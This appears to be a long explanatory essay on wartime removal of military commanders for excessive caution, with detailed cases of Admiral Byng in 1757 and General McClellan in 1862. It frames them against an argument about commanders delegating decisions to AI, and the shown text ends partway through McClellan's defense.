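# Removing Wartime Commanders for Caution, and Whether It Would Push Them to Delegate to AI

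## What it means to remove a commander for caution

A military commander is an officer with legal authority over a unit, ship or larger force and responsibility for what it does. Superiors can remove a commander before the officer's term ends. In peacetime they usually do so after something visible has gone wrong, such as a collision, a scandal or a bad inspection. In wartime they have sometimes done so because they judged that the commander did too little or acted too late. The best-known cases run from 1757, when the Royal Navy shot Admiral John Byng, to 2003, when an American colonel lost command of his Marine regiment during the advance on Baghdad. Historians still argue over several of these cases, including whether caution was the real reason.

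These old cases now bear on an argument about artificial intelligence. Armed forces are acquiring software that proposes or ranks options for a commander. A commander could also let a system choose and carry out actions within set limits, with no human approving each one. The argument is that in a major war commanders would do this for fear of deciding visibly more slowly than an enemy or a fellow commander. It depends on the claim that an officer in war is more likely to lose his post for being slow than for being wrong.

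### Command, and the ways an officer loses it

Under the U.S. Army's *Army Command Policy* (2025), a commander is a commissioned or warrant officer whose grade and assignment give them primary authority over a military organization or territory. Because the authority belongs to the post, an officer who leaves it keeps the rank but can no longer give that unit orders. The President is the only civilian who may exercise command, and each commander answers to the one above for everything the unit does or fails to do.

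Most officers leave command by rotation. A successor takes over when their tour ends, commonly after two or three years, and nobody infers anything from it. Retirement need not imply a judgment either, though an early one can hide a removal. Navy Times reported that Admiral Alvin Holsey was leaving U.S. Southern Command, the headquarters for Latin America, less than a year after taking it over. The timing alone was bound to raise the question of whether he had been removed.

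Relief for cause is the removal of an officer from command because a superior judges the officer's performance or conduct inadequate. In the Army, a higher-ranking commander may relieve a subordinate after losing confidence in them because of misconduct, poor judgment, inability to complete assigned duties or a similar reason. The superior normally gives the subordinate formal counseling first, but can skip it when it is impractical. Any commander can suspend a subordinate immediately, but the relief becomes final only when the first general in the subordinate's chain of command approves it in writing. A general who relieves a subordinate needs no further approval.

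The U.S. Navy calls formal removal "detachment for cause." *Officer Detachment for Cause* (2007) lists four grounds: misconduct, gross negligence or complete disregard of duty in a significant event, poor performance over a long period, and loss of confidence. The last applies only to officers in command and is far easier to meet than the others. In the rule's own example, a superior should not remove an engineering officer for failing one engineering assessment unless the officer was grossly negligent or completely disregarded his duties. A ship's captain, however, can be removed if his immediate superior has lost confidence in him and can explain and support that with facts, and an admiral concurs. The captain may reply in writing, usually within 15 days, but a superior who thinks the mission is at stake can relieve him first and send the paperwork afterwards.

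Neither service lists caution as a ground for removal, but a superior can treat slowness as poor judgment or a failure to complete assigned duties, and does not have to show that the subordinate broke any rule.

Unlike removal from command, a court-martial is a criminal trial, with charges, evidence and a sentence that can include prison or dismissal from the service. It can convict an officer of dereliction of duty, a culpable failure to perform a duty, which is a graver finding than an error of judgment. The Navy instructs superiors not to use detachment as a substitute for discipline, and the relieved officer usually stays in uniform. Chuck Hoskinson said on The Kojo Nnamdi Show's radio program *Conduct Unbecoming* (2012) that a "fired" captain generally goes to another job in the Navy. Detachment still seriously harms the officer's career, because it goes into the permanent record, where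 the boards that decide promotions and future commands will see it.

Political leaders can also remove commanders, and for reasons unrelated to the battlefield. President Truman relieved General Douglas MacArthur in 1951, during the Korean War, for defying an order not to air his views in public. Stars and Stripes' *Historical perspective on relief for cause* lists this removal among wartime cases in which leaders thought a swift decision was essential to prevent a disaster or hasten victory.

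### Errors of commission and omission

An error of commission is harm caused by something a commander did, while an error of omission is harm or a lost chance caused by failing to act or acting too late.

Suppose two destroyer captains reach the same harbor mouth in fog, both due at a training exercise that morning. One goes in, scrapes a sandbar and bends a propeller. By evening there is a damage report, and an officer is investigating. The other captain anchors outside until the fog lifts and misses the exercise. His crew is slightly less practiced as a result, but no one records that loss or could measure it. Perhaps waiting was right. If it was wrong, the Navy may not find out until the crew has to do in war what it missed in training.

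Figures from the Navy fit this picture. The Naval Inspector General's *Commanding Officer Detach for Cause Study* (2010) counted 80 commanding officers relieved between January 2005 and September 2010, about one percent of those in command each year. An earlier edition of the Naval Inspector General's *Commanding Officer Detach for Cause Study* had found 78 between January 1999 and June 2004, so the rate barely moved. The 2010 team sorted its cases under four headings:

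- a significant event, such as a collision, a grounding or a failed inspection
- poor performance by the command as a whole
- an abusive or unhealthy climate aboard
- personal misconduct by the commanding officer

Misconduct accounts for 43 of the 80, and about half of those 43 involved adultery, harassment, sexual assault or an inappropriate relationship. There is no category for caution. A captain removed for timidity could in principle be counted under poor performance, which accounted for a little over two officers a year, but the team did not count such cases separately.

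Of the 11 reliefs for a bad climate, 10 followed a criminal investigation or a formal complaint to Congress or an inspector general. Only one began when a superior noticed the trouble during ordinary supervision. Superiors who had relieved captains after collisions and similar events told the team that the event had not necessarily decided the matter, because the investigation afterwards had found ignored procedures or long-tolerated bad work. It seems to follow that a captain with equally slack habits and better luck would have finished the tour with a clean record. A captain whose only fault was to pass up chances would be safer still, since nothing would have prompted an investigation.

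*Stars and Stripes* describes peacetime removals as rare and often the result of an officer challenging superiors. One percent a year is rare, but challenges to superiors do not explain the Navy's cases. They may better explain removals of generals and admirals than those of the commanders and captains studied.

Peacetime evaluation catches some errors of omission as well as errors of commission. A failed inspection often means that somebody left maintenance undone, which the inspector found by using a checklist. Evaluation misses the opportunities a commander failed to take, because no checklist covers them and in peacetime there is no enemy to show the consequences.

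Officers have complained about the effect of this for decades, usually calling it "zero defects". A Pentagon news story, *Perry Says Military Needs Bold, Daring Leaders* (1996), described it as an outlook in which one makes no mistakes, questions no decisions and never brings bad news. It cited a 1995 Army survey of 24,000 soldiers, according to which telling the truth in such a command ended careers faster than stupid mistakes did. The Marine Corps Association's *Zero Defects and the Defense Officer Personnel Management Act* argues that a leader determined to have no flaws in his command pulls every decision up to his own level. This can produce good results for a while and help subordinates win their next promotion, but over time it smothers initiative and "fosters acts of omission".

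The U.S. Naval Institute's *Mission Command and Zero Error Tolerance Cannot Coexist* extends the point to promotions, suggesting that Ernest King, Chester Nimitz and Raymond Spruance, admirals who led the American fleets in the Second World War, would probably not reach even the rank of captain today. Spruance had a reprimand from the Secretary of the Navy on his record, and Nimitz had run a destroyer aground as a young ensign. The Spokesman-Review reported in October 2025 that minor matters a civilian personnel office would settle informally could resurface when an officer went before a promotion board. Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, had just promised in a speech to end the practice. In the same speech, quoted by the blog The Dignified Rant (2025), he complained that risk-averse officers "execute not to lose instead of to win".

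Most of this evidence is testimony from people who want the system changed, and the 1995 survey measured what soldiers believed about their commands, which may differ from what happened to careers there. But those beliefs may affect officers' behavior more than the actual outcomes do. An officer who expects running aground to end his career will anchor in fog whether or not he is right.

### The claim in its strong and weak forms

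War is supposed to reverse this. An enemy can use a day's delay to win a battle, so the harm from waiting becomes visible, and superiors under pressure have the motive and the power to replace the commander who waited.

The strong form of the claim is that wartime superiors punish caution more than they punish errors of commission. The weak form is only that they punish caution more in war than they did in peace. The weak form can be true when the strong form is false. For example, an army might relieve ten officers for blunders and none for caution in peacetime, then forty for blunders and ten for caution in wartime.

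The weak and strong forms also need different evidence. Peacetime removals for caution are so hard to find that a few clear wartime cases would do much to support the weak form. But American forces have removed so few commanders for their performance in battle since 1945 that the weak form may not hold for every war. The strong form needs a count of commanders who attacked rashly, lost men and kept their posts. Those officers are hard to find because there is no removal order to search for.

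Counts of removals are also hard to interpret because peacetime promotion may favor careful officers. If it does, an army will enter a war with more timid commanders than reckless ones, and it could relieve more commanders for timidity than for recklessness even if superiors treated both faults alike.

The strong form has official standing in at least one service. *Warfighting*, the U.S. Marine Corps' basic statement of doctrine, tells leaders to be lenient with junior leaders' errors of overboldness and to "deal severely with errors of inaction or timidity". Lack of orders is no excuse for doing nothing. This is an instruction and does not show whom the Marines have removed. Its leniency is for junior leaders, and it does not permit recklessness. The manual also counts as boldness a "nervy, calculating patience" that lets the enemy commit himself before the Marines strike. A Marine who waits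 for a good reason is therefore not timid by the Corps' own standard, and the dispute in a given case may be entirely about whether the reason was good.

The difference between the two forms matters to an officer weighing the risk to his own career. If the strong form is true, acting in haste is safer for him than waiting. If only the weak form is true, waiting is riskier than it used to be, but a blunder may still hurt his career more, including a blunder by an AI he had delegated to.

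### Four questions for every case

The reason a superior gives at the time of a removal is often a stock phrase. Notices in Navy Times repeat "loss of confidence" from one commander to the next, whatever the underlying cause. The Navy used the phrase in 2024 when it relieved the captain in charge of its leadership and ethics school, although the headline of the press account, *Commander of Navy Leadership and Ethics Center Fired over Personal Conduct* (2024), gave the cause as personal conduct. Older cases may have no stated reason to examine. According to Junge's dissertation on Navy removals from 1945 to 2015, *From Pillar to Pillory*, the Navy did not announce most removals before 2000, official ship histories often leave them out, and some officers were ordered never to discuss theirs.

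Orders, dispatches, investigations and private letters can confirm or contradict the stated reason for a removal, so they need to be checked against one another. The Naval Inspector General's team found performance reports written after a relief that did not mention it. One captain, removed over an affair with the former wife of a man in his command, received praise as a mentor and a grade of 4.0 in every category, when only a grade below 3.0 counted as substandard. The record of 1942 has the same problem. A recount published by the Naval Submarine League found that most reliefs of American submarine captains had more complicated causes than passivity alone.

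Excessive caution means failing to act, or acting late, when a superior judges that the available forces and information justified action. Superiors are sometimes wrong, far from the fighting, or looking for someone to blame, so judging a removal requires knowing how many troops or ships the commander actually had, what condition they were in, and what he knew about the enemy at the time. If a more aggressive officer with the same means would have done no better, the removal punished the commander for his circumstances.

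What happens afterwards, both to the officer and under his successor, helps in judging a removal. If the army later gives the officer another combat command, that casts some doubt on its original decision. If the successor moves faster and wins, that is some evidence that the removal helped, but successors also tend to arrive with reinforcements and fresh supplies, and they may face an enemy the previous commander had already worn down.

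All four answers are vulnerable to hindsight, because people usually call a commander "too cautious" once they know the result. Michael Junge (2018), a Navy captain and former commanding officer, made the general point in defense of officers whom the Navy had punished, among them the captains of two destroyers that collided with merchant ships in 2017. "Their decisions were not wrong - the outcome was," he wrote. That goes too far as a judgment on the collisions, since the Navy's own investigations found serious failures of seamanship, but it is a sound warning about how people judge commanders, especially for caution. A general who waits two days for reinforcements looks patient if the enemy retreats in the meantime and timid if the enemy digs in, though he made the same decision on the same information.

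A superior's complaint about a subordinate's slowness is much better evidence of excessive caution if it was written before the battle went badly than if it was first made afterwards.

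## Admiral Byng's execution in 1757 and its effect on other captains

In the spring of 1756 a French army of about 16,000 landed on Minorca, a Mediterranean island that Britain had held since 1708, and besieged Fort St Philip, where fewer than 3,000 men guarded the harbor. The Admiralty, the board in London that ran the Royal Navy, sent Vice-Admiral John Byng with a fleet to save them. Byng had joined the Navy at thirteen and had a solid reputation, but he had never commanded a fleet in battle.

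### The battle off Minorca

On 20 May Byng met a French fleet with twelve large warships, the same number as his own. Fleets of the period fought in a line of battle, a single file that let each ship fire its broadside at an enemy sailing parallel to it. Byng was upwind of the French, so he could choose when to attack. He came down on them at an angle, and his leading ships took heavy fire while the rest, including his flagship, were still out of range. According to Club Troppo's *One reason why Britannia ruled the waves* (2014), the captain of his flagship pointed out that he could reach the French center by leaving the line. Byng refused, because the Navy had dismissed Admiral Thomas Mathews for leaving the line in an earlier battle off Toulon.

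The French withdrew toward evening, and Byng did not pursue them. Neither fleet had lost a ship, and about forty men had died on each side. In partial defense of Byng, the Washington Examiner's *Tragedy at Sea* notes that the Navy's standing Fighting Instructions gave an admiral little help in controlling a battle and did not suit aggressive tactics.

Byng waited near the island for four days and then called a council of war, a meeting of his captains and the senior army officers aboard. Such councils were common at the time. The council chose to return to Gibraltar for repairs. Before the fleet could sail again, a ship arrived from England with orders removing Byng from command. The fort surrendered on 29 June.

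Whether Byng was too cautious depends on the decision. His refusal to leave the line is easy to understand, because he knew what had happened to Mathews. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Nelson and Court Martial Tradition* (1929) describes a Navy that held a court-martial after almost every important battle, trying the admiral after a defeat and one or more captains even after a victory, often over trivial faults. An officer of Byng's generation could get into trouble for attacking in the wrong way as well as for failing to attack, and Mathews's punishment for attacking wrongly had helped cause Byng's failure to press his attack.

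Byng's decision to leave for Gibraltar is harder to defend. He told the Admiralty that attacking again before he had repaired his ships would waste men, because he could not stop the French. Anglican Way's *The Curious Case of Admiral Byng* gives a similar defense from the historian Joseph Krulder, who stresses that the French fleet was the one that withdrew and that Byng stayed off Minorca before the council met. But the garrison held out for forty days after the battle, and the besiegers depended on supplies brought by sea. A fleet with as many ships as the French might have made those supplies much harder to deliver. It might also have lost a second battle and left Gibraltar exposed, as a cautious admiral would have feared.

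### The charge and the sentence

The Navy tried Byng under the twelfth of its Articles of War, the criminal code for everyone in the fleet. As The Gazette's *The execution of Admiral John Byng* explains, Parliament had recently revised that article to make death the only penalty for an officer who failed to "do his utmost" against an enemy in battle or pursuit. The article covered failures due to cowardice, disaffection (disloyalty) or negligence. The court cleared Byng of cowardice and disaffection but found that he had failed to do his utmost, which by implication left negligence.

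The revised twelfth article allowed the court no sentence but death. By contrast, Panickssery's *Explaining British Naval Dominance During the Age of Sail* quotes the tenth article, under which a captain who failed to prepare for a fight or to encourage his men faced "death, or such other punishment" as the court thought he deserved. Under the twelfth, a court that thought an admiral had made a culpable error that did not deserve death could only convict him and ask for mercy. The officers who tried Byng unanimously asked for mercy, according to Forces News' *Admiral Byng Executed For Not Trying Hard Enough*. William Pitt, the leading minister in the House of Commons, told George II that the Commons also leaned toward mercy, but the king refused. On 14 March 1757 Byng knelt on a cushion on the deck of HMS *Monarch* in Portsmouth Harbor and dropped a handkerchief as a signal, and a platoon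 of marines shot him. In 1779 Parliament changed the twelfth article to allow lighter penalties.

Many writers have called Byng a scapegoat for the ministry, with considerable evidence. In his history of the Royal Navy, William Laird Clowes called the ministers "very negligent". They had intelligence as early as October 1755 that the force gathering at Toulon was meant for Minorca, and more reports came in November and December, yet Byng did not sail until April 1756. If the fleet had arrived before the French landed, it might have prevented the siege. Having ignored these warnings, the ministers had good reason to want the public to blame Byng.

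That explains his arrest and trial better than his death. The Duke of Newcastle's ministry, which had sent him out late, fell in November 1756, before the trial began, and Pitt belonged to the government that replaced it. StrategyPage's *In Memory Of Admiral Byng* (2017) attributes his death to bad publicity over the Navy's earlier execution of a junior officer. That could plausibly explain why the law threatened senior officers as severely as junior ones, but not why the king refused to grant mercy.

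Byng was charged with caution, which is uncommon among the cases that follow, and the officers who judged him thought the penalty excessive. His execution did not help recover Minorca, which Britain regained by treaty in 1763. The remaining argument for the execution is that it improved the rest of the Navy. Voltaire joked about this in his novel *Candide*, where a bystander explains that the English find it wise to kill an admiral from time to time "to encourage the others".

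### How the Admiralty watched captains it could not see

The Admiralty had good reason to want captains encouraged to fight. A message could take months to reach a ship, and nobody ashore could check how hard a captain had tried to catch an enemy, so he could always blame the wind. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which one party acts on behalf of another who wants something different and cannot observe the effort. The Admiralty wanted the captain to fight enemy warships, while he might have preferred to stay out of danger, or to chase merchant ships, which were safer to attack and brought him prize money.

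In *The British Navy Rules* (2002), the economist Douglas Allen argued that this problem explains some of the Navy's odder regulations. Many of them "technically hindered" its ability to fight, he wrote, but made it easier to tell who was avoiding a fight. The clearest example is the line of battle, which was stiff and often indecisive but gave every captain a fixed place, so the admiral and the neighboring ships could see if he left it. The preference for the weather gage, the position upwind of the enemy, worked similarly, because a damaged ship there tends to drift toward the enemy and cannot easily slip away. Lieutenants kept the ship's log, so the captain's account was not the only written record. The Articles of War required him to engage any enemy of roughly his own strength, and he automatically faced a court-martial if he lost his ship.

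The way the navy gave out promotions and ships reinforced the rules. *Patronage for Productivity* (Voth and Xu, 2019) found that among British officers with the same length of service, each additional enemy ship captured raised the chance of promotion to post-captain, the rank that brought command of a larger warship, by 14.5 percentage points. Officers without a ship waited ashore on half pay, so the Admiralty could punish without trial a captain it doubted by denying him a ship.

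Farrell (2005), in *Rum, Sodomy and the Nash*, objected that Allen treats the Navy's rules as an efficient solution to a monitoring problem, which he considers typical of economists who study institutions. The objection is fair. A rule can help superiors catch shirkers even if no one adopted it for that purpose, and it can outlive its usefulness. Byng's battle shows the harm that the rule of keeping to the line could do, since he followed it when leaving the line might have brought on a real fight. Still, Allen's account makes sense of the twelfth article's severity. If the Admiralty will rarely catch a captain avoiding battle, it needs a heavy penalty for the few it does catch.

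### What happened to the relatives of convicted officers

People who think the execution worked usually cite the Navy's record afterwards. Yagi, in *To Encourage the Others* (2018), says that Byng's death had a profound effect and made other officers more willing to fight. His example is Admiral Edward Boscawen at the siege of Louisbourg, in Canada, in 1758. Boscawen is a poor example, because he had already attacked a French squadron and captured two of its ships in 1755, when Byng was still in good standing. The Navy also had better ships and better-trained crews as the war went on, which may explain some of its later success.

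The economists Hans-Joachim Voth and Guo Xu made a more careful attempt in *Encouraging Others* (2020). They first found that men related to Byng "performed markedly better after his unexpected death". They then extended the test to 963 courts-martial and found that when a court convicted an officer, the battle performance of captains related to him "improved sharply". Officers who had other important connections improved little, both after Byng's execution and after other severe sentences. Voth and Xu conclude that the effect came mainly from losing an influential connection.

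Their summary gives no percentages for these changes and refers only to "battle performance". The two economists probably measured it much as they did in the closely related 2019 paper. For that paper, they used Threedecks, a database that naval enthusiasts maintain and the National Maritime Museum cites, to follow 5,848 British officers and 3,904 ships from 1690 to 1849. They added up the enemy ships each officer had captured or sunk and the actions he had taken part in. They checked a random one percent of the careers against standard reference works.

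To illustrate the comparison, suppose two captains each took one enemy ship a year before 1757. Afterwards, one of them, Byng's cousin, took two a year, while the other, who had no convicted relative, took one and a half. The second captain's gain of half a ship a year represents changes that affected everybody, such as a busier war with more enemies at sea. The cousin gained a full ship a year, so only the remaining half can be attributed to being related to Byng.

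*Encouraging Others* dates from March 2020, and IDEAS, an index of economics research, still listed no later or published version in April 2026. The series it appeared in carries a warning that its papers are often preliminary. Voth and Xu also describe the case imprecisely. They say Byng died for failing to recapture Minorca, but the garrison was still holding out on the day he fought.

### Fear of punishment or loss of a patron

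This comparison cannot show whether Byng's execution encouraged the Navy's officers in general, as Voltaire joked it was meant to. Every officer knew that Byng had been shot, so if the news made all of them bolder, it made the comparison group bolder too, and that shared effect cancels out. The comparison measures only the additional response of officers with a personal tie to Byng, and most of the "others" Voltaire had in mind had no such tie.

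The finding about other connections also counts against simple fear as the explanation. Byng was an admiral, a member of Parliament and the son of a viscount, and none of it saved him. If fear were the cause, his death should have alarmed well-connected captains more than most. Yet captains who still had another powerful friend barely changed, even though they had lost a relative just as the others had.

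Losing a patron fits this pattern better, and it could have worked in two ways. A captain with a powerful friend might expect that friend to excuse a poor showing. Without him, the captain has more to fear from a court-martial, so caution becomes more dangerous. In that case punishment does matter, but only for officers who think it could reach them. The other possibility is that a captain with no patron to recommend him has to earn his next ship by capturing enemy ships. That has little to do with punishment, and it would be equally true if his patron had died of an illness.

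An obvious test is to compare captains whose patrons were convicted with captains whose patrons died naturally. If both groups improved equally, punishment would have had no additional effect. In a later paper that comes close to this test, *Legacy on Deck*, Voth and Xu found that sons of naval officers captured about a third more enemy ships than other officers, and that the advantage held where the patron had already died. The sons therefore did not owe their success to a living protector, but this doesn't show whether they fought harder after he died.

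There are other possible explanations. A captain may have wanted to clear the family name. The Admiralty may also have stopped employing the weaker relatives of a disgraced officer, which would make those still at sea look better even if none of them had changed. Nor were the 963 trials necessarily all about caution. Losing a ship led automatically to a court-martial, so some of the accused had presumably fought and been beaten. A nephew would lose his patron whether the conviction was for timidity, rashness or misconduct. The broader result is therefore evidence about the effect of punishing well-connected officers, and much weaker evidence about punishing cautious ones in particular.

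Execution is also a far harsher penalty than the loss of command that George Marshall's U.S. Army imposed on generals in the Second World War, so even a clear effect on captains in the 1750s would be a poor guide to the effect of removal without trial.

### Whether more fighting meant better results

The score in the 2019 paper counts battles fought as well as ships captured and sunk, so a captain can raise his score simply by joining more battles. Part of a "sharp" improvement could therefore reflect only that captains were taking more risks.

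The best evidence on this point comes from a different comparison, between captains with relatives at the top of the Navy and captains without. In *Patronage and performance in the Age of Sail*, Voth and Xu counted 172 fights between two single ships, which were chance meetings that no patron could arrange. British captains won 67 percent of them on average, and those with a relative at the Admiralty won 87 percent. Both groups lost 9 percent. Captains without connections ended 24 percent of their fights without a result, compared with 3 percent for those with them. The connected captains almost never broke off, and they won fights that would otherwise have been draws, without losing more ships.

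This supports persistence, with some limits. Connected captains commanded only some of the 172 ships, so the 87 percent may rest on a small number of fights, and a count of ships lost leaves out the men killed in winning. No one had frightened these captains into persisting, either. Voth and Xu think the admirals knew which of their relatives had the temperament for it and promoted them. A timid captain who fights on because he fears a court-martial might do worse.

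Persistence also worked because the British were usually better at fighting. In the Napoleonic Wars the Royal Navy lost 166 ships, while its enemies lost 1,201. Benjamin and Tifrea (2007), in *Learning by dying*, found that British captains' death rate in combat fell by 98 percent between 1660 and 1815 while the Navy's success rose, and they credit long wartime experience and large financial rewards. O'Brien and Duran doubt that seamanship, bravery and incentives come close to explaining British superiority at sea, in a period when the Navy grew into the largest in the world. On either view, a captain who refused to break off usually had a better crew than his opponent. In the War of 1812, American frigates that were handled as well or better captured several British ones.

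## Lincoln's removal of McClellan in 1862

President Abraham Lincoln watched Major General George McClellan for fifteen months before removing him from command of the main Union army in the American Civil War, whereas the court that convicted Byng had one battle and one council of war to judge him by. Lincoln had complained in writing about McClellan's slowness since the spring of 1862. Much of their correspondence survives, so readers can check the reason for the removal against what both men wrote at the time.

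McClellan had rebuilt the Union army defeated at Bull Run in July 1861, and his soldiers loved him for it. In an Army history, *The Virginia Campaigns, March–August 1862* (2016), Kolakowski puts his force at over 105,000 men, against 45,000 Confederates at Centreville, thirty miles west of Washington. McClellan believed he was outnumbered. When the Confederates left Centreville in March 1862, his troops found that some of the cannon in the abandoned works were painted logs. On 11 March Lincoln removed him as general in chief of all the Union armies but left him in command of his own army, officially so that he could concentrate on capturing Richmond, the Confederate capital.

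### Yorktown and Richmond

McClellan shipped his army down Chesapeake Bay and landed it on the peninsula southeast of Richmond. On 5 April his leading troops met a line of forts and dammed streams that ran from Yorktown across the peninsula. The Confederate general John Magruder held it with 10,000 or 11,000 men. He marched them in circles and had horses drag branches to raise dust, to make his force look larger. That evening McClellan telegraphed Lincoln that the enemy was "in large force" and asked for the return of a corps of his army that Lincoln had kept near Washington.

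Historians disagree about how large McClellan's numerical advantage was. Encyclopedia Virginia's *Peninsula Campaign* puts it at four to one, and the American Battlefield Trust's *Yorktown* puts it at ten to one. Much of the difference probably comes from whether they count troops still on their way, since about 50,000 had landed by 1 April and another 50,000 were coming.

Lincoln replied on 6 April that McClellan had over 100,000 troops and had better break the line "at once". McClellan objected that he would have only 85,000 when everyone had arrived. In his letter of 9 April, Lincoln replied that the army's own returns gave 108,000 and asked what had become of the other 23,000. He had kept the corps back because McClellan had left fewer than 20,000 unorganized men to protect Washington. His main reason for attacking immediately was that "by delay the enemy will relatively gain upon you",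 since the Confederates could gain strength faster by digging and bringing up men than McClellan could through reinforcements. Lincoln ended the letter with "But you must act."

Lincoln was right about the delay. By 17 April General Joseph Johnston had arrived, and 62,000 Confederates held the Yorktown line and a second one behind it. After inspecting a weak point in the line, Johnston remarked that "no one but McClellan could have hesitated to attack". McClellan spent four weeks bringing up siege guns, planning to open fire on 5 May, but Johnston withdrew his army just before that date.

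An assault in the first days might still have failed. McClellan had poor maps and faced rain, and a Vermont brigade that broke into the line on 16 April had to withdraw because nobody reinforced it. But Lincoln complained before anyone knew how the campaign would end, so his complaint does not depend on hindsight. He also gave a testable reason for it, which proved correct within about a week.

By late June McClellan was a few miles from Richmond. On 25 June he telegraphed Edwin Stanton, the Secretary of War, that the enemy reportedly had 200,000 men. If they destroyed his army, he added, "the responsibility cannot be thrown on my shoulders". General Robert E. Lee, who had replaced the wounded Johnston, attacked the next day. Kolakowski counts 90,000 Union troops against 85,000 Confederates in the Seven Days' Battles that followed. The Confederates lost 20,000 men and the Union 16,000, yet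 McClellan retreated. At Malvern Hill, the last battle, General Fitz John Porter beat off every attack and offered to advance, but McClellan ordered the army back nine miles to the James River.

McClellan's estimates of enemy strength were far too high throughout 1862. The table compares them with the figures in Kolakowski's book and in the Army's companion volume, *The Maryland and Fredericksburg Campaigns, 1862–1863* (2015), by Jamieson and Wineman.

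| When and where | McClellan's figure for the enemy | Historians' figure |
|---|---|---|
| April and May, Yorktown | 100,000 to 120,000 | 62,000 at most |
| Late June, Richmond | 180,000 to 200,000 | 70,000, or 85,000 with reinforcements |
| September, Maryland | at least 120,000 | about 50,000, falling to 38,000 |

Many of these numbers came from Allan Pinkerton, a former Chicago detective who ran McClellan's intelligence. Kolakowski thinks Pinkerton tended to tell McClellan what he wanted to hear. McClellan still defended the figure of 180,000 in his official report of August 1863.

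The best defense of McClellan on the Peninsula is that, if he believed these numbers, his caution was a reasonable response to bad information. But he had already seen the painted logs at Centreville, and he could have questioned Pinkerton much harder. Lincoln's complaint on 9 April also concerned the size of McClellan's own army, which McClellan could count without spies.

McClellan's temperament probably mattered too. After a battle in early June he wrote to his wife, "Victory has no charms for me when purchased at such cost." The sentiment was humane, but Lincoln needed a general who would accept such losses.

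### The troops McClellan held back at Antietam

In August the government withdrew the army from the peninsula, and at the end of the month Lee defeated another Union general, John Pope, at the Second Battle of Bull Run. On 2 September Lincoln put McClellan in charge of Washington's defenses, over Stanton's objections, because he thought nobody else could restore the troops half as well. McClellan restored them within days. When Lee crossed into Maryland with about 50,000 men, McClellan followed him faster than Lee had expected.

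On 13 September two Union soldiers found a copy of Lee's orders wrapped around some cigars. McClellan learned from it that Lee had split his army into several parts. But the orders gave no troop numbers, and he continued to believe that he faced at least 120,000 men.

The armies met on 17 September at Antietam Creek, near Sharpsburg. McClellan had about 72,700 effective men. Lee had about 38,000, with the Potomac River behind them. McClellan planned to strike both ends of Lee's line and then the center, but his troops attacked in turn, a division or two at a time, and Lee moved men from quiet parts of his line to threatened ones. About 1 p.m. two Union divisions drove the Confederates out of a sunken farm lane in the center. Jamieson and Wineman consider this McClellan's best opportunity to split Lee's army, but think smoke kept him from making out the situation from his headquarters.

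The figures for each part of the field add up to about 50,000 Union troops engaged and about 34,000 Confederates. McClellan therefore kept more than 20,000 men out of the main fighting, mostly in the corps of Porter and William Franklin, while Lee used almost everyone he had. The Union lost about 12,400 men and the Confederates about 10,400.

A large reserve made sense if Lee had 120,000 men, because most of them had yet to appear. That number became harder to believe as the day went on and Lee came close to defeat in two places without sending them in. By the next morning Lee had no fresh divisions left. McClellan telegraphed the general in chief, Henry Halleck, that the battle would probably resume that day, but he did not attack. Lee's army crossed the river that night.

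McClellan had still forced Lee out of Maryland. Unlike Byng, who lost the island he was sent to save, McClellan won the campaign for which he is most often called too cautious. The victory also gave Lincoln the occasion he had been waiting for to announce that he would free the slaves in the rebel states.

### The letter of 13 October and the removal

On 20 September part of Porter's corps crossed the Potomac after Lee, and the Confederates drove it back. One new regiment, many of whose rifles were defective, lost 269 men. McClellan's main army then stayed north of the river for more than five weeks. Lincoln visited it at the start of October and ordered McClellan to advance soon afterward. Segal (2013) notes that the New York Times later called McClellan's failure to comply "disobedience".

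After waiting a week, Lincoln tried to persuade McClellan in a letter dated 13 October 1862. He began by reminding McClellan of "what I called your over-cautiousness", and asked whether McClellan was not being over-cautious in assuming that he could not do "what the enemy is constantly doing". Lincoln then went through McClellan's reasons for staying put.

McClellan had said he could not feed his army at Winchester, in the Shenandoah Valley, without first repairing the railroad from Harpers Ferry. Lincoln answered that Lee was already feeding his army there, from a railhead about twice as far away as Harpers Ferry and with perhaps half as many wagons. He added that repairing the line would use up the autumn and that the plan "ignores the question of time".

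Lincoln also proposed a route. McClellan was nearer to Richmond than Lee, and his roads were as good. Lincoln compared Lee's route to the arc of a circle and McClellan's to the chord, the straight line joining the arc's ends. If McClellan took the shorter route, Lee would have to race him to Richmond or turn and fight in the open on the way. Lincoln wanted the fight near Washington rather than at Richmond, where Lee would be behind fortifications. He ended the letter by saying it was "in no sense an order".

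That last phrase left the decision with McClellan, who replied on 17 October that he had not yet had time to consider the letter fully and was not committed to any particular plan.

The army still had not moved on 25 October, when McClellan sent Halleck a cavalry colonel's report that 128 of his 267 horses could not leave camp because of sore tongues, lameness and sore backs. Lincoln saw the report and asked in a telegram, printed in the *Official Records* volume on Antietam, what McClellan's horses "have done since the battle of Antietam that fatigues anything". McClellan replied the same evening that six regiments had covered 200 miles chasing the Confederate cavalry commander J. E. B. Stuart, who had just ridden around the Union army. He added that other troopers had marched 78 miles in a day and that the cavalry was guarding 150 miles of river.

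McClellan's reply was a good answer to the question as Lincoln had worded it. But Michael Burlingame, a Lincoln biographer quoted in House Divided's *Letter to George McClellan (October 25, 1862)* (2013), thinks McClellan missed the larger point, that the army as a whole was idle.

The army began crossing the Potomac the next day. On 29 October Lincoln telegraphed, "I am much pleased with the movement of the army." On 5 November he ordered Halleck to relieve McClellan, and on the night of 7 November an officer from Washington brought the orders to the army's camp.

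In 1864 John Hay, one of Lincoln's secretaries, recorded in his diary Lincoln's explanation for the change within a week. Lincoln told Hay that he had seen how McClellan could intercept Lee on the way to Richmond and had made that the test. In the first days of November 1862, part of Lee's army got between McClellan and Richmond, and Lincoln removed McClellan. Lincoln gave this account two years later, while running for re-election against McClellan, so he may have made his reasons sound neater than they were. But the account fits his letter of 13 October, which described the same race to Richmond in detail.

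### McClellan's defense

McClellan's first defense was that his army was in no state to march. His memoir, which the Antietam Institute has put online, has a chapter on the shoes, clothing, blankets, tents and horses he had requested but not received. He had assembled the army in early September from the remains of two defeated armies. About a quarter of the men at Antietam had no experience, and one in six became a casualty there. He also claimed that Lincoln had approved of his course of action during the October visit.

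Halleck disputed the shortages. McClellan seemed to have written that his army was getting only 150 horses a week, and Halleck found that the government had issued 8,754 in six weeks, or 1,459 a week. McClellan said in his official report that his original dispatch gave the number as 1,050, in both words and figures. If so, somebody garbled it on the way to Washington, and the two men really disagreed over whether the army was getting 1,050 or 1,459 horses a week. McClellan may well have needed more, since Confederate cavalry raids were a real problem. After Stuart's ride, McClellan reported that he could collect fewer than 1,000 horsemen to chase Stuart.

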